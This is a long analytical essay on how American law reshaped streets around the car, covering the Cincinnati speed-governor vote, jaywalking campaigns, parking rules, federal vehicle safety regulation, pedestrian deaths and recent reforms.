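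The ordinance went to a vote in November 1923 and lost by 92,427 to 14,012. Its opponents had raised $7,365.50 from some 2,200 donors, while its supporters had only $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, whose own car had hit a four-year-old boy in 1915. In full-page advertisements, the opponents warned that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city" because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a driver could put the car in neutral and coast downhill at any speed, which was a fair objection in a city with so many hills.

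Money probably doesn't explain the whole result. Only a third as many people voted for the ordinance as had signed the petitions. Its opponents included the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council as well as business groups, and many people who voted no cannot have owned a car.

Many police chiefs still supported governors after the defeat. When the magazine *American City* asked police chiefs in 1926 whether their cities should require them, 318 said yes and 161 said no. The limits they suggested ranged from 20 to 55 mph and averaged about 35, so many wanted a milder rule than Cincinnati's.

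In *Fighting Traffic*, Norton (2008) treats the Cincinnati campaign as a turning point because it changed how the winning side argued. Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs, which began calling themselves "motordom" in the mid-1920s, had usually supported local safety campaigns, even ones that blamed cars. The petition showed them that many city people were willing to limit the car itself. Norton argues that motordom then stopped trying to meet other groups' standards. Parents had asked what was fair, police had wanted order, and engineers had wanted to move people efficiently. Motordom instead talked about freedom, and described any use of the street that slowed cars as a misuse.

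Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already made the argument in January 1920, when he said that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". Manufacturers later had a commercial reason to listen as well, since car sales fell in 1923 and 1924, according to a review of the book in Automobile and American Life (2009). What happened in Cincinnati seems to have persuaded the rest of the industry that Hayes was right.

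### Jaywalkers

The car industry promoted the word "jaywalker" but did not invent it, though it often gets the credit. A jay was a country bumpkin. The earliest use Norton found is from 1909, when Chicago chauffeurs complained that their joy riding would do no harm if there were less jaywalking. In a Kansas City cartoon of 1911, jaywalkers were people who got in the way of other pedestrians. When New York's police commissioner applied the word in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

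Safety campaigners did much to spread the term "jaywalker". In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted it at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, gave out cards in 1921 telling people they were jaywalking, and one couple collected about fifteen by deliberately crossing in the wrong places. At a New York safety parade a few years later, a Model T drove slowly and repeatedly into the back of a clown.

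Norton counted the articles in five large newspapers that used the word, and found 119 through the end of 1922 and 124 in 1924 alone. A standard American dictionary included it that year. Attempts to find an equally effective insult for drivers failed. "Jay driver" never became common, nor did "flivverboob", which came out of a 1922 competition that the American Automobile Association (AAA) held with a $25 prize.

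Motordom also tried to change how newspapers reported crashes. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave papers blank accident forms. Reporters filled them in, and the Chamber sent back statistics and safety advice. Before any forms came back, its spokesman, George Graham, had announced that pedestrians were to blame in most accidents. In November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, said it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected "a smoke screen".

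The timing supports Cobb, but safety campaigners were making similar claims in the same years, and the Chicago Motor Club was buying newspaper space to blame pedestrians directly, so it is difficult to tell how much difference the forms made.

Schools may have mattered more in the long run, because children who learned in the 1920s to stay out of the road could have been teaching their own children the same by the late 1940s. By the late 1920s the AAA was the leading provider of classroom safety lessons, many of which relied on peer pressure. In 1925 a jury of Detroit pupils convicted a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week, while 1,300 schoolchildren watched.

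### The Los Angeles ordinance

Los Angeles was the first city to control pedestrians reasonably well. Pedestrians there had ignored earlier police orders not to walk in the road. They had also ignored signs, paid for by the Automobile Club of Southern California, that prohibited jaywalking, a word that did not appear in the traffic code.

In 1922 the club joined the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a coalition. The street railways belonged to it too, but its president, Paul Hoffman, was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old former English teacher who was finishing a doctorate on city government at Harvard. The city council passed the ordinance he wrote that November, and it took effect in January 1925.

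McClintock told the press that the old common law rule, which gave everyone equal rights in all parts of the road, had to give way to "the requirements of modern transportation". Under his ordinance, pedestrians downtown had to stay within crosswalks and obey signals, and jaywalkers faced fines. At crossings without signals, pedestrians could raise a hand to stop traffic.

The ordinance worked better than earlier rules mainly because of how the city introduced it. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club helped persuade the city to delay enforcement while the club publicised the rules. In the last week before enforcement, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about them. At first, the police blew whistles at jaywalkers instead of fining them, and most offenders went sheepishly back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. This also kept cases away from judges, who might have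 ruled that the ordinance conflicted with common law rights. Arrests became more common later, and the following winter a visiting reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals.

Lefferts described the method to the National Safety Council in 1927. Motordom also promoted it through the US Department of Commerce, whose traffic conference had produced the Uniform Vehicle Code. Results elsewhere were less impressive. In Washington, the traffic director, a former AAA executive, had 83 pedestrians arrested in a crackdown at the end of 1925. Only 45 appeared in court, and the judge let them go after they joined a "Careful Walkers' Club" he had just invented.

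### Parking at the kerb

A parked car takes up part of the street even when nobody is using it, and the law was traditionally against this. Ben-Joseph's *From Chaos to Order* quotes an 1812 English court ruling against a man who left his wagons too long in a public street: "The King's Highway is not to be used as a stable yard." Shill writes that American cities broadly prohibited street parking until the early 1900s.

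Los Angeles banned parking downtown in April 1920. The council expected the ban to inconvenience few people, because nine out of ten who came downtown arrived by streetcar. But one department store reported that business was down 15 percent by the third day, and on the ninth another merchant claimed that downtown trade had fallen by 40 percent. *Hate permit parking and pricey lots?* (Morrison, 2021) describes a protest parade of hundreds of cars, organised by merchants and suburban women and led by the film star Clara Kimball Young. The council gave in after 17 days. That was too soon to tell whether shoppers would have come back by streetcar, and the merchants had an incentive to exaggerate their losses.

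New York's ban on overnight parking lasted much longer on paper than in practice. *When overnight curbside parking was illegal* (Cap'n Transit, 2012) explains that leaving a car in the street overnight was originally illegal in the same way as leaving any other belongings there. But garages cost money, and the police had too few officers on duty at night to ticket everyone. *How overnight parking ban broke down* (Cap'n Transit, 2012) describes an April 1947 newspaper report that police precincts had received a confidential order to ticket only cars that blocked hydrants or caused unusual hazards. The police commissioner denied giving the order.

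New York City eventually changed the law to match what drivers were doing. Hey Ridge's *How Parking Your Car on the Street Became Legal in Brooklyn* (2016) dates the new rules to the end of 1954, when the city replaced a three-hour limit after midnight with a 24-hour limit in residential areas. But Strong Towns' *The Dangerous Side Effects of Free Parking* dates the change to 1950 and says the AAA had urged it. The city now has about three million street parking spaces, and roughly 95 percent of them are free.

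### Parking in the zoning code

Free kerb space soon ran out, and cities began making builders supply more parking on private land. *Shifting Gears* (Gould, 2022) reports that Columbus, Ohio, introduced the first known requirement for an apartment building in 1923. Such rules were still unusual then. In 1922, Sacramento had limited parking instead, prohibiting private garages for more than four cars in its exclusive residential zones. *History of Sacramento's Parking Mandates* (Dodge, 2023) dates the city's first minimum parking requirement to 1950. Most American cities adopted minimums in the decades after the Second World War, for nearly every kind of building, including churches and tennis courts.

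The requirements also grew. Sequeira, in *Cities, including Missoula, target parking to promote more housing*, compares the rules in Columbus:

| Building in Columbus | Spaces required in 1954 | Spaces required in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 one-bedroom apartments | 100 | 150 |
| Restaurant of 2,500 square feet | 9 | 34 |

Shill explains that planners typically estimate the most cars that would arrive if parking were free, then require enough spaces for all of them. This has the same flaw as setting speed limits by how fast people already drive. Free parking encourages people to come by car, and their cars justify more parking. The extra spaces also push buildings further apart, which makes walking less practical.

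Existing residents have a good reason to defend parking requirements. If a new apartment building has too little parking, its tenants will compete with them for free spaces at the kerb. The cost of the required spaces falls mostly on developers and future tenants, many of whom don't live in the city yet and so can't vote there. In Los Angeles County, parking now takes up about 14 percent of the incorporated land.

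### Fuel taxes

Until the early twentieth century, cities paid for streets mainly by charging owners of adjoining property. They then relied increasingly on bonds, which all taxpayers had to repay. Oregon introduced the first state tax on motor fuel in 1919, and every state had one by the early 1930s.

States often reserved fuel tax revenue for roads. A Massachusetts law that went to a referendum in November 1924 split the balance of its road fund equally between local roads and state highways, according to the City of Somerville's election archive. In 1934 Congress further encouraged states to reserve the money by cutting highway aid to those that diverted motor taxes to other purposes. As people drive more, a reserved fuel tax raises more money, which the state can spend only on making driving easier.

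Norton points out that fuel taxes paid for very little of the cost of city streets in the 1920s. They became more important as state highways entered cities, and motorists began to argue that the roads belonged to them because they had paid for them, though other taxpayers had paid too. Fuel taxes are also a crude way to charge for street space, which Norton compares to a department store selling everything by the pound. A driver pays about the same for a mile of empty country road as for a mile of crowded downtown street.

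Street railways had no such fund. Cities treated streets as a public responsibility but expected the railways to cover their own costs, because railways could collect fares.

### Did the public choose this?

In *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession* (1987), the historian Scott Bottles writes that Los Angeles residents turned to cars largely because they were fed up with railway companies that ran too few streetcars, refused to build lines across town and bribed officials. The number of cars in the county rose from 161,846 in 1920 to 806,264 in 1930.

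Bottles also rejects the popular theory that General Motors destroyed the city's streetcars. The company did invest in a firm whose subsidiary bought one of the two main systems in 1944 and replaced streetcars with buses. But the previous managers had decided four years earlier to replace nearly all the streetcars, and most residents had taken to the car long before that.

Clay McShane, another historian, gives more credit to an alliance between car interests and city planners, who wanted to rebuild crowded downtowns around the car. He also starts the story earlier. According to Open Library's summary of his *Down the Asphalt Path*, cities had banned early horseless carriages, and the bans disappeared in the 1890s after cities redesigned their roads for trolleys, light carriages and bicycles. On this account, people began to think of streets as routes for traffic before many of them had seen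 a car.

Norton thinks both accounts leave out the pedestrians. In his view, motordom had to persuade people that cars belonged in the street before engineers could rebuild cities for cars.

Statements by planners and engineers in the 1920s suggest that they were not simply allied with the car industry. In 1924 Harland Bartholomew, an engineer for St. Louis's planning commission, said that it would be "financially impossible" to provide for unlimited traffic and that cities should start by reducing unnecessary trips. Norton calls this a typical expert view. Many traffic engineers saw parked cars as a waste of street space. But some of the experts who later favoured cars had the industry's support, including McClintock, whom Studebaker executives backed.

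Los Angeles is the best evidence for Bottles's argument, but it had a small downtown, mild weather and an exceptional number of residents who could afford cars. Norton calls it the least representative city in America on this question. Yet its traffic ordinance became the national model. Cities where most families still had no car copied rules from the city with the country's highest car ownership, which suggests that organised promotion mattered more than local demand.

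The Cincinnati vote is harder to reconcile with Norton's claim that a democratic majority did not choose the transformation of the street. Cincinnati asked voters to accept slower cars in exchange for safer streets, and 87 percent refused. Nobody asked voters whether pedestrians should give up their rights, but Bottles's account still explains the result better than Norton's does, even allowing for the opponents' larger budget.

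Norton's sources are also better evidence of what motordom tried to do than of how much it achieved. Parents already knew that traffic was dangerous, and many people would have left the road out of fear without a publicity campaign. The campaigns probably changed who got the blame when people stayed in the road. The Los Angeles ordinance gave pedestrians the right to stop cars by raising a hand, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody was using it, because "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop.

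## Why did the law regulate drivers and leave the car's design alone until 1966?

After Cincinnati's voters rejected speed governors in 1923, American lawmakers mostly left car design to manufacturers for the next forty years. States required working brakes and headlamps, and after *MacPherson* more buyers could sue over a faulty part. But no government body decided how a dashboard or a steering column should perform in a crash.

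Safety campaigners thought bad driving caused most crashes, and a popular phrase blamed "the nut behind the wheel". They concentrated on the "three Es" of education, enforcement and engineering, and by engineering they meant roads. The historian Amy Gangloff told the design podcast 99% Invisible that in the first half of the twentieth century hardly anyone considered that the car itself might affect a person's chances of surviving a crash.

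The car industry paid for much of this safety work and supplied some of its leaders. From 1926, Studebaker funded a traffic research bureau at Harvard under Miller McClintock, who had written the Los Angeles ordinance. In 1937 carmakers set up the Automotive Safety Foundation, with Studebaker's Paul Hoffman as president. It gave money to universities, police training and safety groups. When President Eisenhower formed a national traffic safety committee in 1954, he chose the president of General Motors to chair it.

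The three Es protected carmakers, but there were also good safety reasons for them. Deaths per mile driven fell by about two thirds between the mid-1920s and the mid-1960s, and better roads and more experienced drivers must have contributed. The campaigners were also largely right about what causes crashes. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, cites a federal survey that attributed about 95 percent of crashes to driver error or road conditions, and only 2.4 percent to vehicle failure.

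But a crash and an injury can have different causes. A driver's mistake may explain why his car hit a tree, but not why the steering column went through his chest.

### What engineers already knew

Hugh DeHaven had worked this out after surviving a plane crash while training as a pilot in the First World War, when he concluded that a knob on his safety belt had injured his abdomen. He later dropped eggs onto padding and found that an egg could survive a hundred-foot fall onto three inches of rubber. He also tracked down people who had survived falls from tall buildings. In both cases, survival depended on spreading the force over enough time and enough of the body.

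In 1953 DeHaven began a year-long study with the Indiana State Police, comparing photographs of wrecked cars with reports from doctors and coroners. He found that hard dashboards and sharp steel knobs caused many of the injuries, and that rigid steering columns often impaled drivers. Carmakers had already patented a column that would collapse in a crash, but it did not become standard equipment until 1967.

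Gangloff thinks companies feared that any discussion of safety would remind customers that driving was dangerous. They also believed that safety did not sell. Ford tested this in 1956 by advertising safer door latches and steering wheels, with seat belts as an option. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, but it had also done so the year before, so the result was poor evidence. Many people in the industry still took it as proof.

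Inventors had also tried to protect people outside the car. From the car's early years, they patented fenders and nets meant to catch pedestrians before the wheels hit them, and many cities already required something similar on streetcars. None became standard on cars. Some might have helped at 10 mph, but a net probably wouldn't have done much good at 40.

### How Congress came to act

By the early 1960s, some public health researchers were studying crashes the way they studied disease. William Haddon, a doctor at New York State's health department, thought of the energy released in a collision as the cause of the injury, much as a microbe causes an infection. Public health officials had cleaned up the water supply without waiting for everyone to become careful, and engineers could likewise make crashes less harmful without first making people drive better.

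Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this research to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. The book accused carmakers of not using safety devices they had already patented. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings that summer. Senator Robert Kennedy got General Motors to admit that it had spent about $1.25 million on outside safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit.

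General Motors then hired an investigator to look for damaging information about Nader. The investigator found none, the story leaked, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised to Nader at a Senate hearing. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it that September.

The Act created a federal agency, first headed by Haddon, to set safety standards for new cars. After some reorganisation, it became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, as the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. Its standards had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety. Congress wanted the agency to make companies develop protection they would not have developed by themselves, and told it to put safety ahead of cost.

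The General Motors scandal probably made the law stronger and sped up its passage, but the Senate had taken up the subject before the scandal broke. Other conditions had changed since the 1920s. DeHaven's research had shown that design mattered, and workable devices were already available. Deaths had risen by more than a third in five years, to about 50,000 in 1966.

The victims had changed too. In the cities of the 1920s, most of the people killed were on foot, and many families had no car. By 1966 most of the dead were drivers and passengers, and most families owned a car. Safer cars would therefore protect most voters and, unlike the speed governors proposed in Cincinnati, would not force anyone to drive more slowly. The Act also benefited carmakers by preventing states from setting different standards on anything that a federal standard covered.

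### From standards to recalls

Congress had also given the agency the power to oversee recalls of defective cars, almost as an afterthought. By the mid-1980s this had become its main activity. The number of vehicles recalled under its supervision rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. No major new standard for passenger cars took effect between 1974 and 1986.

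Mashaw and Harfst attribute the change mainly to the courts. Companies could challenge a standard before anyone had tried to comply with it, and the agency lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a standard was practicable, but the agency had little because it was trying to require devices that were not yet in general use.

The agency's most important defeat came in 1972, over a rule requiring "passive restraints", such as airbags, which work without any action by the occupant. A federal appeals court decided that the agency's crash test was not objective enough. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

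The court's ruling also left in place an alternative way of complying, a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models and the public hated it. Supporters estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring it or any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

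Judges were much more willing to uphold recalls. The agency had only to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It did not have to prove that anyone had been in an accident, or even explain why the part had failed. In a 1975 case about broken wheels on General Motors pickups, a court held that a failure could count as a defect even if owners had overloaded their trucks, as long as the company could have foreseen the overloading. American judges had been handling cases about faulty wheels since *MacPherson*, but they were new to cases in which a federal agency told an industry what to invent.

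Congress also preferred recalls. In 1974, in the same amendments that banned the seat-belt device, it made carmakers repair recalled vehicles free of charge.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history, telling a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data supported neither the claimed slowdown in rules nor the claimed surge in recalls. The shift still seems real, since the agency's own review describes the gap in major standards. It is harder to say how much of it the courts caused. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst blamed the legal environment rather than pressure from the industry, but the two are difficult to separate because companies brought many of the lawsuits. One car executive reportedly said that fighting the agency over little things kept it from getting to the big ones.

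The benefits of recalls are uncertain. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, wrote that nobody really knew whether recalls justified their costs. In a statistical study, the economists Bae and Benítez-Silva found that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent on average, which would be a large effect given how few crashes begin with a defect. Recalls also do nothing about a car whose intended design is dangerous.

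The agency began writing more rules again around 2000, mostly when Congress told it to. These rules generally required equipment that carmakers were already installing or had promised to install, so companies had little reason to sue. Even then, progress was slow. By late 2024 the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress had ordered in three laws since 2012. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

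### How many lives did the standards save?

A federal study estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,500 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of these. Improved steering columns came second, with 79,989.

These figures count everyone the equipment saved, including people in cars whose makers had fitted it voluntarily, so the standards saved fewer. Mashaw and Harfst also note that, according to the agency's own research, much of the long fall in the death rate would have happened without the technology. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. Later researchers mostly found a much smaller offset. Even if the standards account for only a quarter of the total, they saved more than 150,000 people.

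### People outside the car

Congress wrote the 1966 Act to protect "the public", which includes pedestrians. In *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, Shill argues that NHTSA has nevertheless treated pedestrians as almost outside its mission, because the agency grew out of a consumer movement and pedestrians are not the ones buying cars. American pedestrian deaths rose by more than 46 percent in the 2010s, far faster than other road deaths.

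| | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians killed | 5,494 | 6,374 | 6,565 | 7,593 | 7,080 |
| Share of all US road deaths | 15.5% | 17.3% | 16.8% | 17.8% | 18.0% |

*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) is the source of these federal counts, and it also projects 6,732 deaths for 2025 from state figures. The states count slightly more deaths than the federal government does, and the projected total is 7 percent lower than their total for 2024.

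Larger vehicles are part of the problem. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which tall, blunt front ends raised a pedestrian's risk of death by 43.6 percent compared with low, sloping ones. But larger vehicles cannot be the whole explanation, because deaths have fallen since 2022 without American vehicles becoming noticeably smaller.

Other rich countries regulated pedestrian protection much earlier than the United States. Japan and the European Union both began applying standards to new models in 2005. Japan's covered the head, and Europe's covered the legs as well. NHTSA helped write an international standard that governments were due to vote on in November 2008, according to an NHTSA notice (2008). Many countries adopted it, but the United States did not propose to do so until September 2024, in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024).

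The proposal would require a vehicle's hood to cushion the head of a child or adult in impacts at up to 25 mph. It would cover passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, including the large pickups and SUVs that are less common in most other countries. By early December 2026 the agency had apparently neither finalised the rule nor withdrawn it. Its July 2026 plans put self-driving vehicles first and gave most other rules low priority, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

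Adopting the rule would not close much of the gap with Europe. NHTSA estimated that it would save 67 lives a year, equal to about 1 percent of the pedestrians killed in 2024. The rule concerns how hard a hood is but would not limit how tall a vehicle's front can be.

NHTSA has made more progress with information for buyers. In 2024 it decided to add pedestrian tests to its car safety ratings, using methods taken largely from Europe's ratings programme. Streetsblog USA's *Trump May Want to Let Automakers Hide Pedestrian Safety Records* (2018) reports that an earlier plan for such ratings stalled after General Motors objected, although Toyota, which already had to meet Japan's rules, supported it. After the 2024 decision, carmakers asked for more time and got an extra year. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models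 from ten manufacturers passed in the first results, released in September 2026. A model that fails can still be sold, and the danger is mainly to pedestrians rather than to the person who buys it.

Automatic braking could do more for pedestrians than softer hoods. An April 2024 rule requires nearly all new cars to brake automatically for people and other vehicles by September 2029, and NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the industry's trade group asked a court to overturn the rule. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 2031. Its administrator says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology has not improved as fast as expected, especially at high speeds and in poor light.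 Most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so poor performance at night is a real problem, but a later deadline also gives companies less reason to fix it quickly.

Trade agreements may now weaken the rules elsewhere. In August 2025 the European Union and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, according to Transport & Environment's *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives*. A month earlier, Japan had reportedly agreed to admit American cars that do not meet its safety requirements. If the EU goes ahead, manufacturers could sell pickups there that never had to pass a pedestrian safety test.

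## Which early choices were really path-dependent?

Rich countries still have different rules on protecting pedestrians, and lasting differences like these are the best sign of lock-in. The table below shows how eight rules fare on each part of the four-part test.

| Rule | Alternative at the time? | Original reasons gone? | What made change costly | Places still differ? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
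| Red flag and low speed limits | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Not locked in |
| Side of the road | Yes | Yes | Coordination, then sunk investment | Yes | Locked in |
| A driver in every vehicle | No | Yes | Very little | Yes, for now | Not locked in |
| Fault liability | Yes | Mostly | Insurers, then trial lawyers | Yes | Probably until 1970, doubtful since |
| Fixed insurance minimums | Yes | Yes | A larger premium rise with each year of delay | Yes | Weakly locked in |
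| Restrictions on pedestrians | Yes | Partly | Habit and street design | More in law than in practice | Law no, habit perhaps |
| Parking minimums | Yes | Partly | Residents, and buildings already standing | Yes | Rule no, buildings yes |
| Safety rules aimed only at drivers | By the 1950s | Yes | Carmakers and habits of thought | Yes, on pedestrians | Ended in 1966, except for pedestrians |

Of the eight choices, only the side of the road is clearly path-dependent, and it is probably the least harmful. Driving on the left works about as well as driving on the right, so Britain loses little by being stuck with it. The driver requirement doesn't qualify because the drafters of the 1949 treaty had no alternative to reject. Nobody at the time could have built a practical driverless car.

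### Fault, insurance minimums and car design

The fault rule looks locked in until about 1970. Germany had used strict liability since 1909, and the Columbia Plan offered an American alternative, but insurers who had built their business around fault helped to defeat the plan.

The case for path dependence in the fault rule is weaker after 1970. Four of the states that switched to no-fault later switched back, which they would probably not have done if the fault rule had survived only because it was hard to replace.

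By contrast, the Canadian province of British Columbia replaced its fault rule with a no-fault scheme in May 2021, despite opposition from trial lawyers. A public company sells the province's basic car insurance, so no private insurer stood to lose that business. This probably made the change easier, but one province is limited evidence.

The problem with insurance minimums built up more slowly. California could have tied its 1967 minimum to prices, or required unlimited cover for injuries, as Britain does. In 1968, keeping up with inflation would have added a few hundred dollars of cover, and few drivers would have noticed the difference in their premiums. By 2024, catching up would have meant multiplying the minimum by more than nine. As in Arthur's table, waiting made a full correction more expensive. But the legislature could always make a partial correction, and eventually did, so the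 lock-in was weak.

The exclusive focus on drivers lasted about forty years and ended with a single Act of Congress. Carmakers had helped keep vehicle design off the agenda, but they regularly redesigned their models, so they could adapt when Congress required changes. The United States still lacks similar protection for pedestrians. This is probably not lock-in, because many manufacturers already meet pedestrian standards in other countries, and the cost of adopting one does not seem to have grown much. The government may simply have given pedestrian protection a low priority.

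### How long streets and buildings last

Rules on walking and parking are harder to judge, because they are hard to separate from the streets and buildings around them. Street layouts rarely change. Londoners rebuilt on almost the same street plan after the fire of 1666, and San Franciscans did so after the earthquake of 1906. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2025) note that street patterns have usually survived wartime bombing too.

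An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A century of sprawl in the United States* (Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, 2015), measured how American street layouts changed over a century by counting how many roads meet at each junction. A crossroads scores four, a T-junction three and a dead end one. A low average means many cul-de-sacs, so people must often take a long route to somewhere close by. The researchers dated the streets mainly from tax records, which gave the age of some 23 million properties in 226 counties. Those counties contain about a third of the country's urban population.

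From the mid-1920s, new streets became steadily less connected, and the decline sped up after 1950. The average for new junctions fell to about 2.60 in 1994, then recovered to 2.83 by 2012, roughly the level of the 1960s. Counties that had poorly connected streets in 1992 mostly built more of them between 2008 and 2012. Decisions made over fifty years earlier were good predictors of what developers built.

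This could be path dependence, since a developer has little reason to build a walkable neighbourhood if there is nowhere to walk to. But the researchers acknowledge that hills and local politics, which also persist, could produce the same pattern.

Their evidence about law is only suggestive. New streets improved most in the counties containing Austin and Charlotte, two cities with policies that favoured connected streets. But Portland, Oregon, had such policies for a long time, and its metropolitan area ranked no better than the middle on a broader measure. The researchers also had no national database of zoning rules to test the effect properly.

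More importantly, the layout of a street does not determine who can use it. In 1900 children played in the road in Manhattan, and by 1930 drivers expected them to stay out of it. The rules had changed almost completely, but a block would have scored the same in both years because its pavement and junctions had not moved.

Buildings are easier to replace than streets, but the pattern they form can also last. In *Vestiges of Transit*, Brooks and Lutz (2019) studied land near the former streetcar lines of Los Angeles County, which had all closed by 1963. They explain their early results in *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods*, an article in Zócalo Public Square. They measured the distance from each of the county's 2.3 million properties to the nearest former line and looked up the population density of the neighbourhood. Land within half a kilometre of a line was more than twice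 as densely populated as land two kilometres away.

Other features of these places, such as nearby major roads, explained about a third of the pattern. The later *What if you build it and they don't come?* (Brooks and Denoeux, 2021) reports a difference of about 1,000 people per square kilometre between land a third of a kilometre from a line and land a kilometre away. The gap was about as large in 2010 as in 1940, but density near the lines nearly doubled over those years, so the gap shrank in relative terms.

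Old apartment blocks only partly explain the higher density near the old streetcar lines, because buildings put up after 1963 follow the same pattern. Zoning is a more likely explanation. Los Angeles adopted its first general zoning code in 1922, and near the streetcars it largely permitted what builders had already built. About 30 percent of properties now have a different designation, usually a stricter one, but these changes were unrelated to the old lines, so the original difference remained. Zoning still allows about 25 percent more homes on residential land near the lines. Once Brooks and Lutz accounted for zoning, the difference in density disappeared.

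This suggests that the law preserved the pattern, but the city may have kept allowing dense building in these places because people wanted to live and trade there. Shops attract residents, who attract more shops. Brooks and Lutz could not separate the two explanations and concluded that regulation and this kind of clustering reinforced each other.

They were also studying land laid out for streetcars. Land laid out for cars may be just as slow to change. Tysons, a business district outside Washington, is an early test. Developers built it entirely around the car, but in 2014 it gained four railway stations, and the county changed the zoning to allow more homes. Brooks and Denoeux report that about 12,000 homes had been built by the time they wrote and another 30,000 approved. The goal was roughly 50,000 by 2050. Making the area pleasant to walk in was taking longer.

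### Repealing the rules on walking and parking

Several places have recently loosened or repealed their restrictions on pedestrians. In March 2021 Virginia barred police from stopping people just for jaywalking. Streetsblog USA's *These U.S. Communities Are Making Safety Progress After Jaywalking Reform* (2022) explains that this was part of a package against pretextual stops, which the Supreme Court had allowed in *Whren*. Nevada made jaywalking a civil matter the same year, and Kansas City repealed its jaywalking ordinance.

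California took two attempts to decriminalize jaywalking. Witness LA's *CA Bill Could Bring Freedom To Cross The Street Without Fear* (2021) reported that Black Californians were up to 4.5 times as likely as white Californians to be stopped for jaywalking. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill in October 2021. According to UC ITS's *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Decriminalizing Jaywalking on California Streets*, he agreed that enforcement was unequal but feared the bill would lead to more deaths.

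He signed a different version the next year. Since January 2023, police in California may stop a pedestrian for these offences only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision, according to Vote Smart's *Limits Police Enforcement of Prohibition on Pedestrian Jaywalking*. Norton, quoted in Ionescu's *California Jaywalking Law a Step in Right Direction* (2022), wrote that the law "does not exactly decriminalize jaywalking", because it still leaves the police plenty of discretion.

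New York City went further in February 2025, when it began letting pedestrians cross mid-block or against the signal, though they must give way to traffic that has the right of way. The council member who sponsored the law said that more than 90 percent of jaywalking tickets in 2023 had gone to Black and Latino people.

Opponents of these laws argued that the threat of a fine keeps people from taking risks, as Disability Rights California's *Racial justice, pedestrian safety fuel jaywalking debate* describes. So far there is little sign that they were right, but the evidence is poor. Streetsblog USA looked at early counts from places that had changed their laws and found no noticeable effect on deaths or serious injuries. Virginia's pedestrian deaths then rose sharply in 2022 and fell back in 2023, so a year or two of counts is weak evidence.

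In California, pedestrian deaths fell from 1,208 to 1,057 in the first year of the reform, according to Market Urbanism, a blog that favours looser planning rules. That was a larger fall than in the country as a whole. There is no obvious reason legal jaywalking would save lives, so something else probably caused the fall, and it could have hidden a small increase in deaths from the reform. New York's results will also be hard to interpret, because the city began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan a month before its jaywalking law took effect.

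There is even less evidence about whether the reforms changed how police treat pedestrians. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) found large racial disparities in jaywalking stops, but its data end in 2022, before the new law. The RIPA Board, California's advisory board on police profiling, argues in its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) that places that cut back on pretextual stops have seen less profiling and better public safety. That claim covers all kinds of stops, and most stops in California start with a traffic violation. California's legislature has ordered an evaluation of the jaywalking law's effect on safety, due by January 2028 under *Vehicle Code section 21949.5*.

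Santos and colleagues also suggest why repeal may not change much. Wide main roads with few crosswalks encourage people to cross between junctions, and such roads are more common in poorer neighbourhoods. The new law removes most fines but adds no crosswalks.

Parking reform has produced clearer results. In 2017 Buffalo became the first large American city to abolish parking minimums citywide. *Minus Minimums* (Hess and Rehler, 2021) examined 36 major developments from the next two years and found that 47 percent had fewer spaces than the old code would have required. Developments that mixed homes with shops or offices had 53 percent fewer spaces in total than the old minimum, while single-use projects had slightly more.

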